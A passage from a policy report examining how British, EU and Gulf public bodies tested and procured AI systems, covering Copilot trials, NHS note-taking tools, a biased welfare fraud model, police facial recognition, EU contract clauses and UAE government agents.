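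In May the digital minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that DSIT had paused its strategy on when to build or buy technology. It was also moving its data and AI ethics work into a programme for sharing public data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The existing ethics guidance stays online. Murray wanted staff to spend less time writing guidance and more time renegotiating contracts and repairing old systems.

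Other promised safeguards are late. DSIT postponed a framework for AI procurement from January to September 2026, blaming staffing and reorganisation, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The deadline for tracking money meant for replacing old systems slipped from January to May, as PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported, and then to the autumn. In June the Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had marked several of its recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out.

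In a July letter, DSIT's most senior official told the committee that the government had no clear forecasts of demand for AI (Mian, 2026). He hoped to raise digital specialists from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. Eight days after the letter, the new prime minister broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows that GDS moved to the culture department and responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. This could help testing, since the people who set standards no longer work for the department that promotes adoption, but the officials promoting adoption could also stop listening to them.

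### More public records

Transparency improved over the same period. The government's public register of algorithmic tools contained six records in May 2024, 33 in January 2025 and 59 in May 2025, when Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) described the first year of compulsory reporting. The total was 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later collected 136 records from 73 public bodies.

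Departments also met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. Murray continued this work when he stopped writing other guidance. The government was therefore probably not trying to hide limited testing.

The register has gaps. The target left out the agencies attached to departments, and police forces and councils don't have to publish. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that might help criminals or harm a company's commercial interests. Still, someone could look for a decline in testing with little effort by comparing the tests described for tools launched before and after January 2026.

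### Copilot in government offices

On the four-question test for sufficient evaluation, some well-documented British uses of AI come out as follows:

| Use | Tested on its task? | Compared with the old way? | Independent sight of results? | Depth matched the possible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for office work | Yes | Yes, in two departments | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical notes, product tested at nine NHS sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
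| Clinical notes, other products | Varies, often unknown | Often unknown | Often unknown | Often unknown |
| Probation notes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model for Universal Credit advances | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Face search in the police database | Yes, but years late | Unknown | Yes, but years late | No |

Between September and December 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for writing emails, summarising documents and making slides. The Government Digital Service (GDS) published the results in June 2025. Users estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average, and 82% didn't want to go back to working without it. But GDS relied on users' own estimates and had no comparison group.

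The Department for Business and Trade ran a more careful trial in the last three months of 2024. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, most to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. About 300 users agreed to let evaluators analyse their data. The evaluators also watched people do the same tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without the tool. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Although 72% of users were satisfied, the evaluators found no robust evidence that Copilot had made the department more productive.

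The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) later compared survey answers from users and non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, less than GDS had reported. The comparison makes the estimate more credible, though it still relies on what staff said.

The government's five-year agreement with Microsoft on discounted products began in November 2024, in the middle of the trials. The Cabinet Office described it to the Public Accounts Committee as "quite groundbreaking". The agreement set prices but didn't oblige any department to buy Copilot, so the trials could still influence purchases.

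This is a reasonable amount of testing for a tool that drafts emails. The business department also published unflattering findings about a product its staff liked, at a time when ministers were promoting AI. But a department that wanted caseworkers to draft benefit decisions with Copilot would have to test it again on that task.

### AI that takes notes

Doctors in the National Health Service (NHS) increasingly use AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Great Ormond Street Hospital led an evaluation of one product, TORTUS, at nine London sites with more than 7,000 patients. Clinicians using the tool spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

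Those results are about time, but the notes also need to be accurate. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, partly by TORTUS's own researchers, doctors checked nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences from clinical notes. They found that 1.47% contained something invented, and judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one invention. The researchers lowered the rate by improving the model's instructions, and doctors also make mistakes in their own notes. A doctor who reads each draft will catch some of the inventions, but a tired doctor may miss others.

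Other products reached clinics with less evidence. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, warned that staff were widely using note-taking tools that didn't meet its standards. In January 2026 it opened a register where suppliers certify their own compliance. At least some clinics therefore adopted the tools before proper evaluation. The pressure to do so seems to have come from doctors, who wanted to spend less of their evening on paperwork, while NHS England was trying to slow them down.

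Probation officers use similar tools after meetings with offenders. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that the tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings. This figure measures how much officers use the tools, but not how often the summaries are wrong. A mistaken sentence about drinking or threats could influence a decision to send someone back to prison, so the tools need stricter testing in probation than in an office.

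In early 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published research on social workers' use of AI transcription, based on interviews with staff from 17 councils. Many valued the time it saved, but some had found invented or distorted details, including a false suggestion that a client had suicidal thoughts. The interviews don't measure how common such errors are, and the probation tools may be more accurate. The Ministry of Justice could find out by having officers check a random sample of summaries against the recordings.

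### Welfare and police tools that predate the goal

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, usually wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. By 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions was using a machine-learning model to flag advance requests that might be fraudulent. A caseworker reviews each flagged request before deciding whether to pay.

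DWP reported that the model was about three times as good as random checks at finding suspect requests. But the National Audit Office found in 2023 that DWP had limited ability to test for unfair effects on particular groups. An internal analysis in February 2024 found significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis didn't cover race or sex. DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a person made the final decision.

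The public learned of the analysis only in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. The department's checks on the model were not proportionate to the possible harm. A delayed advance can leave someone without money for food, but the department began using the model widely before checking whether some groups would wait longer than others.

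Another DWP tool, an algorithm that flagged high-risk housing benefit claims, performed much worse in live use than in its pilot. In the pilot, 64% of the flagged claims turned out to be wrong, but in live use over the next three years the figure was between 34% and 37%. Councils checked more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Evaluators had tested the tool on the right task, but the department kept using it at much the same scale after its performance fell.

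Police forces have been able to use facial recognition software to search custody photographs in the Police National Database since 2014. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software about ten years later. At one setting, when the person in the search photograph wasn't in the database, the software wrongly suggested a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. An officer has to examine each suggestion, so most wrong ones would not lead to an arrest.

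Police chiefs responded by raising the software's confidence threshold for suggesting a match, which reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The documents became public in December 2025. The police had a thorough, independent test and overrode its findings, so more testing alone would not have protected anyone. They wanted to catch suspects at home, and foreign countries played no part in the decision.

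DWP and the police deployed these tools years before Britain had a G7 goal for AI adoption. Their failures show that British public bodies can test too little even without a race to adopt AI, so poor testing of a newer system is much harder to blame on the race.

### Deals without competition

Since Labour took office in July 2024, public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals worth over £500 million without competition, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). Another 42 deals had only limited competition. The campaign group used figures from Sell to State, a company that collects procurement data.

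The law didn't require a tender for 60% of these deals, usually because the contract was too small. If all of those contracts were below the £207,720 threshold for councils and similar bodies, they would total at most about £35 million. Nearly all the money would then be in the other 110 or so deals, including a £12 million contract between the Ministry of Defence and the start-up Adarga for a military AI platform.

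The total is rough and could be too low or too high. Sell to State searched contract descriptions for terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", so it missed a £240 million defence contract with the American data company Palantir, as well as purchases through lists of approved suppliers. But the largest deal it found pays two consultancies to train civil servants in subjects that include leadership and management. Good Law Project also doesn't say how many AI deals went through competition, or how the share changed after January 2026, so its figures can't show that buyers became less careful.

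Competition and testing are separate. A ministry can run a tender and choose the best-written bid without trying any of the products, or hire one company directly after a long trial. Competition helps mainly by letting a buyer see alternatives and walk away.

The government has also signed memoranda with AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These are voluntary statements about working together, with no binding duty to buy anything, so they didn't legally bypass a tender. They may still give a company an advantage by letting it get to know officials and their data early. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers on its website, though this doesn't prove that the memorandum won Anthropic the work.

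Palantir's history in the NHS shows how large such a head start can become. In 2020 it began helping with Covid data for £1. That December it received a two-year, £23 million contract without an open competition. In 2023 it won a competition for a seven-year NHS data contract that Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026) values at £330 million. Palantir may have offered the best product, but it also had three years' experience inside the health service that its rivals lacked.

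MPs now want the government to use a break clause in 2027, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that in October the government agreed to write a strategy against dependence on single suppliers, but would not commit to using the clause or rule it out. Such dependence makes evaluation less useful, because a buyer that can't easily switch suppliers can do little about a bad result.

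The same MPs found a problem closer to the one Holmstrom and Milgrom described. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), they warned that exaggerated promises, such as £45 billion of annual savings from digital technology, lead civil servants to believe that the government will reward over-optimism rather than honesty. An official who believes that has little reason to look hard for faults. However, the committee blamed hype in general rather than the G7 goal, and the £45 billion figure predates that goal.

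### Slow scaling and closed pilots

Successful pilots in the AI Exemplars programme spread slowly, which suggests that departments were not rushing AI into use. The prime minister had chosen these projects to show what AI could do for public services. Ten months after officials first described the programme, GDS reported that departments could run pilots well but that expanding them took a lot of time and staff. Teams struggled to show early on that the tools were worth the money. Procurement rules and poor data also held them back, and departments kept duplicating one another's work.

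This is good evidence against a general rush, because it comes from the officials in charge of speeding things up. It also shows that demands for evidence of value were still delaying projects. GDS's new plan to back fewer, larger projects and remove the barriers that slow them down matters more for testing. Cleaning up data would help everybody, but the listed barriers also include "difficulties evidencing value", and the quickest way to remove that barrier is to ask for less evidence.

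*Performance review of digital spend* proposes giving departments money for AI in stages, based on demonstrated progress rather than forecasts and long documents. This would reward testing if progress is measured by a fall in wrong decisions during a trial, but not if it is measured by growth in users.

In spring 2026 DSIT closed four of its own AI pilots, Global Government Forum reported. Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Redbox helped civil servants write briefings, Caddy supported advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard was for pharmacists. Murray wanted their developers to work on larger projects, and he called replacing outdated government systems DSIT's most urgent task. The closures came about three months after DSIT's own secretary of state announced the G7 goal, so the department was probably not judging its AI work by adoption figures alone.

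But the closures are weaker evidence of careful evaluation. Murray said the pilots had succeeded and that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them, so failed trials were not why DSIT stopped the tools. Civil servants who used Redbox may switch to a commercial assistant, which is sensible if someone tests the replacement on the same work.

### Procurement as a safeguard

In *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells listed stronger spending controls for high-risk AI among the main recommendations of the Public Accounts Committee's 2025 report. Britain abolished most of those controls a year later. He thinks procurement was never a strong safeguard, and in a 2024 article, *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, he called the British faith in it a "regulatory hallucination".

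Sanchez-Graells argues that because Britain has no general AI law, each public buyer in effect becomes a regulator, responsible for choosing safe products and writing safeguards into its contracts. The buyer has to decide how accurate a system must be and how explainable its outputs must be. Few buyers have the expertise, so they are likely to borrow standards that the industry wrote. They also have a conflict of interest, because the ministry that should block a risky system is usually the one hoping to save money with it. Sanchez-Graells would give the job to an independent authority that sets binding requirements and approves systems before public bodies use them.

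The British cases mostly support him, and they go further in one respect, because better procurement would have done little in any of these three. Officials built the model for Universal Credit advances themselves, so there was no supplier to bind by contract. Some doctors used note-taking tools before their employers had approved them. The police bias depended on a setting that chiefs could change long after the purchase. An authority that approved systems before use, and again after major changes, could have stopped some of these uses.

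The business department's Copilot trial is evidence against the need for an independent authority, since a buyer with a clear interest in success hired good evaluators and published what they found. An independent authority would also need specialists, and the government can't fill half the digital jobs it already advertises. If the authority had to approve every note-taking app, it could create a queue like the one for European medical devices, which would delay useful tools for patients as well as bad ones. It could avoid much of this by reviewing only systems that can affect someone's income, health or liberty. That would have covered the welfare model and the police search, and left Copilot to the departments that use it.

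## What public bodies in the EU and the Gulf bought and tested

Outsiders can often find out what a British department tested, because Britain publishes a register of algorithmic tools and its auditors report to Parliament. The EU's list of public-sector AI projects is much longer but contains almost nothing about testing. In the Gulf, most public information comes from government announcements.

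### What the EU's database counts

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, helps run a database called Public Sector Tech Watch. In May 2024 it contained 1,295 AI projects from the EU and neighbouring countries, including Britain. Of these, 42% were pilots, 40% were in full use and 14% were still in development, according to the European Commission (2024). By March 2026 the database contained 1,805 projects, according to Arias Sierra's analysis in *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*. About 1,555 of these belonged to EU countries or institutions.

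The database doesn't show how many of these projects have a published evaluation. Its 56 columns include a project's funding and the company behind it, but not whether anyone evaluated the project.

The database mostly records the benefits its staff expect, because many of the projects are at an early stage and have had no formal impact assessment, the European Commission explains. Arias Sierra treats the entries as results, counting 918 AI projects that improved public services and 877 that improved administrative efficiency. The staff put each project in one group or the other, so this reading would mean that 1,795 of the 1,805 projects succeeded, or more than 99%, and computer projects don't succeed that often. A minister looking for proof that AI works could easily read the entries the same way.

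Staff find most projects in academic papers, official documents and press coverage, so the total rises when they search harder as well as when governments adopt more AI. The growth from 1,295 to 1,805 therefore doesn't measure how fast governments are adopting AI. The total may also leave out projects that were dropped quietly, such as a council's bad chatbot.

Local governments had put a larger share of their projects into full use than national governments had. The European Commission suggests that national bodies may have more capacity to develop and test new tools, or may face more legal and political obstacles. Another possibility is that local governments buy more ready-made products, which are quick to put into use. That would fit the race models, in which shortcuts are most tempting when testing accounts for most of the delay, but the database doesn't record testing times.

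Some civil servants use AI tools that their employers didn't buy. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which drew on 31 interviews in eight administrations, found staff using commercial chatbots outside official channels. An employer can't test a tool for a task if it doesn't know that staff are using it. As with the British doctors who adopted note-taking tools early, the pressure to adopt AI came from people who wanted to finish their work faster.

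*Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations*, by Commission researchers Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues (2026), warns public bodies against introducing AI quickly just to have more of it. It names funding opportunities, political expectations and general trends as sources of pressure to do so. It calls on governments to monitor whether AI brings public benefits as well as how fast it spreads, but it also advises public bodies to "act swiftly" in moving from pilots to routine use.

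### Contract clauses and rights assessments

The EU has two main ways to get public buyers to ask for evidence. One is a set of model clauses for contracts with AI suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission shared versions in April and September 2023. The group updated the clauses in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds set in advance for the system's purpose. The supplier must give the buyer the test records and enough technical documentation for a third party to check compliance. If the supplier later changes the system substantially, it must check the system again.

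The clauses require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's own offices only if the buyer asks. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and checks its own compliance. No clause requires a comparison with the existing way of working. A buyer who uses every clause would therefore probably satisfy the first question of the four-question test, on whether anyone tested the system on its task, but could still fail the second.

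The clauses also leave the buyer with the hardest decision, which is how often the system must be right. Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the annex where the contract should state this is blank. Filling it in is difficult. Suppose a council wants a program to find mistakes in 10,000 housing claims, of which 200 contain one. A program that never flags anything is right about 9,800 claims, so it is 98% accurate. A useful program might find 140 of the 200 mistakes and wrongly flag 490 correct claims, which makes it 94.5% accurate. If the contract required 95% accuracy, the council would have to reject the useful program but could accept the one that never flags anything.

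The council would do better to set both the share of mistakes the program must find and the share of correct claims it may flag. It should set these figures for each large group of claimants, because otherwise the 490 wrongly flagged people could all be from the same few neighbourhoods. A library of completed annexes for common purchases would help buyers more than refining the clauses further.

Nobody seems to know how many buyers use the clauses. They are voluntary, and the European Commission told buyers to decide case by case whether they were suitable. The Tech Watch database has a field for them, but Arias Sierra doesn't report how often anyone fills it in.

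The other instrument is a legal duty under the AI Act, which requires a public body to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it uses most kinds of high-risk AI. The body must describe how it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify the national supervision authority. The duty starts only in December 2027, with the other postponed duties for listed high-risk uses. Until then such assessments are mostly optional under the Act, although a few governments, including the Dutch, have had their own templates for them for years.

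A rights assessment can improve a test by making officials think about whom the system might harm. But it is a forecast, and officials can complete it without running the system. A hospital might write that its skin-cancer program poses a low risk to patients with dark skin, but only a trial with enough of those patients would show whether that was true. The model clauses make even the supplier's help with the assessment optional.

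Officials may also underestimate the problems that procurement rules cause. At two consultations run by Tangi and colleagues, 119 people chose the conditions for adopting AI that they expected to be hardest to meet. Good data came first, at 58%, while 12% chose public registers of AI systems and 8% chose procurement. The low figure for registers suggests that governments could introduce more of them without much difficulty. Helsinki and Amsterdam each have one already.

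### Chatbots for schools, a software "minister" and French swimming pools

In February 2025 Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme to give upper-secondary pupils and their teachers AI chatbots for learning. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Edu was part of the plan, called it a world first. The programme started that September and covered about 20,000 pupils in its first year.

Teachers can quickly see whether a chatbot answers chemistry questions, but it is harder to tell whether pupils learn more chemistry with it or let it do their homework. Independent researchers from the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how the pupils learn while the rollout is under way. Because the programme covers whole year groups, however, there are few similar Estonian pupils to compare them with. Estonia could have chosen half its schools at random to start a year before the rest. It would still have been first,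 and it would have much better evidence by now.

In September 2025, Greece announced a smaller project with the same company, a pilot of ChatGPT Edu in 20 secondary schools, which left plenty of other schools for comparison. Greece had less of a claim to be first, which may explain the pilot's size, but it may also have had less money or less experience with computers in schools.

Albania, a candidate to join the EU, made the boldest claim. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as the cabinet minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step and that tenders would become free of corruption. Diella had been helping people find services and documents on a government website since January, but that work is not evidence that it can judge bids.

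A good test would be difficult to design. Engineers often test software against past decisions, but if some past tenders were corrupt, a program that agreed with all of them would repeat the corruption. The government could instead submit the same invented bid under two company names to see whether the score changed, or write a specification that only one company could meet to see whether the software flagged it. The second test matters more because people can rig a tender long before any bids arrive.

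When Rama announced the appointment, his government didn't explain how people would oversee the software. Three months later, prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed the software placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations show why the software's developer should not also be its only reviewer, although they don't show that the software is faulty.

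By contrast, nobody promoted a French tax project as a race. Its software searches aerial photographs for swimming pools and checks them against property and tax records. Tangi and colleagues report that it found over 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million, or about €500 a pool. The tax office first tried it in nine French departments for about ten months before announcing a nationwide extension. During the trial, French media reported an error rate of around 30%, partly because the software mistook solar panels for pools.

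A match only starts a procedure to find out whether the owner owes anything, so most mistakes lead to no more than a letter and some annoyance. The same error rate would be disastrous if the software sent out tax bills by itself. The trial was long enough for the stakes, and the tax office learned about the solar panels before using the software nationwide.

| Project | Tested on its task? | Compared with the old way? | Independent sight of results? | Depth matched the possible harm? |
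|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in Estonian schools | Research alongside use | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Albania's procurement "minister" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| French pool detection | Yes | Yes, with existing tax records | Partly | Mostly |

The two projects promoted as firsts have weaker public evidence than the French one. But three projects are too few to establish a pattern, and the French project was also the easiest to test, because an inspector can check a result by visiting the garden.

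### What "buy European" does to testing

The European Commission wants public bodies to buy European AI early, partly to help the industry grow, according to its *Commission steps up efforts to accelerate AI adoption in the public sector*. Having to look for a European product could slow purchases.

A government can buy a European AI product and still be an early adopter. The German state of Baden-Württemberg introduced F13, a text assistant that a start-up developed as a German alternative to ChatGPT. Everyone with access to the state's administrative network has been able to use it since 2024, when 20,000 British civil servants were still trying out Copilot. This one example is not enough to show that European products are generally quicker to buy.

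The Commission is also building a toolbox of AI products that public bodies can reuse, so that they can "move quickly from pilots to real operations". This could save months of searching and negotiation. It also makes it tempting to reuse the test results along with the product, even though a program that sorts letters well in Lisbon has not been tested on letters in Latvian.

Tangi and colleagues argue that European products can give governments more control over their data and make them less dependent on opaque foreign models. The preference for these products means buyers have to consider who owns the supplier, where it keeps the data and whether they can inspect the code. These are reasonable concerns, but the answers don't show how often a product makes mistakes.

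Scoring rules can favour the less accurate product. The European Parliament has suggested criteria that would promote European suppliers in tenders where dependence on foreign technology is critical. Suppose a ministry gives up to 50 points for quality, 30 for price and 20 for European origin. An American product that misreads 4% of letters gets 45 points for quality and 20 for price, 65 in all. A European product that misreads 7% gets 35 for quality, 20 for price and 15 for origin, and wins with 70. If the ministry receives 100,000 letters a year, the European product would misread 3,000 more of them than the American one. The ministry may decide that independence is worth the extra mistakes, but it should know how many to expect. It could also set a maximum error rate that every product must meet before scoring starts.

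A ministry that buys from a young European company partly to help it grow also has a reason not to publish poor results from a later trial, because the publicity might ruin the company.

### The UAE's first four agents

The UAE cabinet issued its order on 23 April 2026. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, supervises the phased rollout, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

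About a month later, the government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes what they do:

| Agent | Job | A serious mistake could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Helps buying teams find suppliers and speeds up their work | An unfair or overpriced contract |
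| Tax audit | Helps check data and review tax returns | A wrong demand for money, or missed tax |
| Customer service | Gives staff information to answer the public | Someone misses a deadline after bad advice |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps fix faults | An online service stays down for longer |

All four sound more modest than the project's aim, which the Dubai Media Office had described two weeks earlier as agents that carry out tasks and make decisions independently. The first agents mainly support staff, so a person probably still sees most of their work before it affects anyone. Starting with assistants is a sensible way to learn if someone counts how often staff correct them. If tax auditors overrule the agent in one case out of five, it should not decide alone.

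The announcement gives no test results or error rates for any of the four, and it doesn't explain who reviews an agent's work or how a person or company can appeal against a decision that an agent influenced. Under the UAE's general tax procedures, a company can still ask the tax authority to reconsider a decision and then take it to a disputes committee, whether or not software was involved. But a company can't argue that an agent was wrong to select it for an audit if it doesn't know that an agent made the selection.

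The state oil company, ADNOC, told the retreat that it had more than 115 agents in areas such as finance and procurement, that it had trained 20,000 employees to build their own, and that use had reached 80% over 90 days. These are impressive adoption figures, but they don't measure whether the agents get things right.

The project also has a common platform, FedAI, which will give federal bodies shared technology for building agents. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that these bodies will reach commercial and open-source models through a single gateway. Such a platform could make evaluation much easier, because one skilled team could test a model for every ministry, record what each agent does and switch off a faulty one everywhere at once. But a bad model update could also reach every ministry at once. An update that worked for customer service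 could make the tax agent worse, so each ministry would still have to test the agent on its own task.

Officials at the same workshop discussed a self-assessment to determine whether a system counts as agentic AI. They expect it to make standards more consistent and support safe use. But the results also affect progress towards the 50% target, and the bodies completing the assessment have to meet that target. A ministry that is behind might classify an ordinary automatic form as an agent, which would be fairly harmless to the public. It is more important that someone outside the ministry separately assess how well each system works.

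### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

Abu Dhabi started earlier than the federal government. In January 2025 it announced a digital strategy with 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) in funding and a plan for more than 200 AI systems by 2027. In October 2025 it added AutoGov, which it called the world's first AI public servant, to its government services app, TAMM. Residents can let AutoGov handle recurring tasks such as renewing a licence or paying a utility bill.

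These are good tasks to start with because users choose to hand them over and soon notice if the electricity bill is unpaid, and officials can usually reverse a mistake. Thousands of users in effect check the system every day, while nobody outside the tax authority can check the federal tax agent. Complaints are still a poor substitute for a trial, since people notice a missed renewal but may not notice a fee that is slightly too high. It is unknown whether Abu Dhabi ran a trial before the launch.

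In Saudi Arabia, the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the interior ministry use a platform called Baseer to monitor crowds at the pilgrimage sites in Mecca. The pilgrimage takes place on fixed dates every year, so the system's deadline cannot be postponed. If the system underestimates a crowd, it could contribute to a fatal crush. Officials could compare its counts with those of trained observers each year. To judge the system, an outsider would need the results of such comparisons, not just a description of what the cameras can do.

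A medical project in Saudi Arabia provides more evidence of testing, although a private hospital group runs it. In April 2025 the group opened what its Chinese supplier, Synyi AI, called the world's first AI doctor clinic. The software questions patients with respiratory complaints and proposes a treatment, which a human doctor must approve. The clinic opened as a trial, and Synyi AI planned to submit the data to Saudi authorities before seeking to operate more widely.

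A project can claim to be first in the world while a doctor still checks every case and a regulator is still waiting for the evidence. The company said the software's error rate in earlier tests was below 0.3%. Early reports mentioned only dozens of patients in the clinic, too few to confirm that rate. Even if the first 50 patients had all received the right treatment, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The clinic would need to treat about 1,000 patients without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.3%.

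### Untested or unpublished

The UAE's tax authority may have tested its tax agent even if outsiders can find no results. It could have run the agent on thousands of old returns and kept the results to itself, as Britain's welfare department at first did with its analysis of the model for benefit advances.

A lack of published test results is stronger evidence that a ministry didn't test its system in countries where ministries that test usually publish. Suppose that 60 out of 100 ministries test their new systems. In a country with little tradition of openness, only 12 of the 60 publish the results, which leaves 48 ministries that tested without publishing and 40 that didn't test. If an outsider finds no results from a particular ministry, the chance that it tested is still 48 in 88, or 55%, only slightly below the original 60%. In a country where 54 of the 60 publish, only 6 of the 46 ministries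 without published results tested, so the chance falls to 13%.

The UAE is closer to the first country, so the lack of published information about tests is weak evidence that its ministries skipped them, and the right answer to most of the four questions about its agents is "unknown". The same applies to Albania's software and to most of the 1,805 projects in the Commission's database. Missing information is stronger evidence in British central government, because departments now have to publish records of their tools, though a record can still leave out test results.

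Stronger evidence that nobody tested a system would be an auditor finding no records of a trial, or an official admitting that there was none. The European civil servants who told researchers about using chatbots unofficially gave evidence of this kind. Timing can also suggest that a system went untested. If the UAE's tax authority had started building its agent on the day of the cabinet's order, it would have had only a month to build and test it, far too little for a tool that can lead to a demand for money. But it may have begun long before, and the government had good reason to have something ready for the retreat.

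Unpublished tests still protect people if officials act on the results, but a company can't use them to appeal a tax demand, and another government that wants a similar agent can't build on them. The UAE's federal audit body could carry out the independent review called for in the four-question test without publishing its findings, but no announcement about the agents mentions it.

### How fast, and who can check

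| Project | From announcement to first use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's AI Leap | About 7 months | The size and design of the programme, and research as it appears |
| French pool detection | About 10 months of trial before the national extension | Pools found, tax collected and a reported error rate |
| Albania's procurement "minister" | Unknown for tenders | Tender notices and winners, but not how the software judges bids |
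| UAE's first four agents | About 1 month | Their names and purposes |
| Abu Dhabi's AutoGov | About 9 months after the strategy | Its tasks, and for users, their own results |

The UAE's federal government has by far the shortest interval, but the intervals don't all measure the same thing. Its cabinet announced a general programme and then launched four tools that ministries may already have been building. Estonia announced a specific scheme and had to negotiate with suppliers and prepare teachers before it could start. Abu Dhabi took longer than Estonia. The table covers only a few projects, all of them prominent, so it can't show that Gulf governments are generally quicker, and certainly not that they test less.

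The EU and the Gulf differ more clearly in what outsiders can check. In the EU, public bodies must advertise large contracts in a common online journal, and most member states let people request official documents. A persistent journalist can often find out what a ministry bought and sometimes how well it works, though she would often learn more about the price than the error rate. The UAE has no general freedom of information law, so there she would have to rely on what the government chose to announce. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, which is mostly about Britain and the EU, complains that people can't see how government AI systems handle their data and that governments lack standard guidelines for deploying them.

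The UAE could improve on this faster than the EU because its federal bodies will share one platform and answer to one cabinet. Thousands of European public bodies buy AI separately, and the Commission learns about many of their projects from newspapers. The UAE cabinet could achieve a world first by requiring each body to publish a page about each of its agents on the platform, with the agent's task, its error rate, the official who reviews its work and how to appeal.

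## Whether competition among allies is the cause

In 2025 and 2026 the British government abolished some central checks on its departments' digital projects, and EU lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk AI. Both decisions came amid rivalry with allied countries, but also amid tight budgets, lobbying by suppliers, pressure from Washington, fear of China and rapid improvement in AI. Any of these other pressures could make officials hurry even if they weren't thinking about competition with allies.

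### What came before the goals

The order of events rules out some causes. In 2022, France proposed extending the EU's planned AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The three governments preferred voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

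The French turn came in late 2023, more than two years before Britain announced its G7 goal or the UAE its order on AI agents, so neither can explain it. Nor can Donald Trump's second presidency, because he had not yet won re-election.

Rivalry among allies could still explain why France opposed binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France had just gained a promising AI start-up, Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023 and whose strongest competitors were American. Ministers can fear falling behind an ally without announcing a first-mover goal. But this rivalry was over developing AI, not adopting it, and France largely lost the argument, since the final Act kept the binding duties.

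Britain's push to use AI in public services also began before the G7 goal. Its action plan dates from January 2025, a year earlier. That March, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to send teams into every department to make the state more innovative and efficient, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The goal therefore can't have started the push, though it may have added to it. The two may also share a cause, since a government that badly wants growth and savings has reason both to buy AI and to promise to adopt it faster than its allies.

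### Savings with a deadline

For British public bodies, the need to save money is the best-supported rival explanation. In March 2025 Reeves told departments to cut their administrative budgets by 15% by the end of the decade and presented AI tools as a way to make the state "leaner and more agile". According to the magazine Big Issue, about 10,000 civil servants could lose their jobs, and the government hoped to save at least £2.2 billion a year by 2030. In its June spending review, the government required every department to save at least 5% by 2028–29. According to the IFS, a research institute that studies public finances, the plans included almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services, £9 billion from the NHS. Unlike the G7 goal, these targets have amounts and dates, and someone in each department has to meet them.

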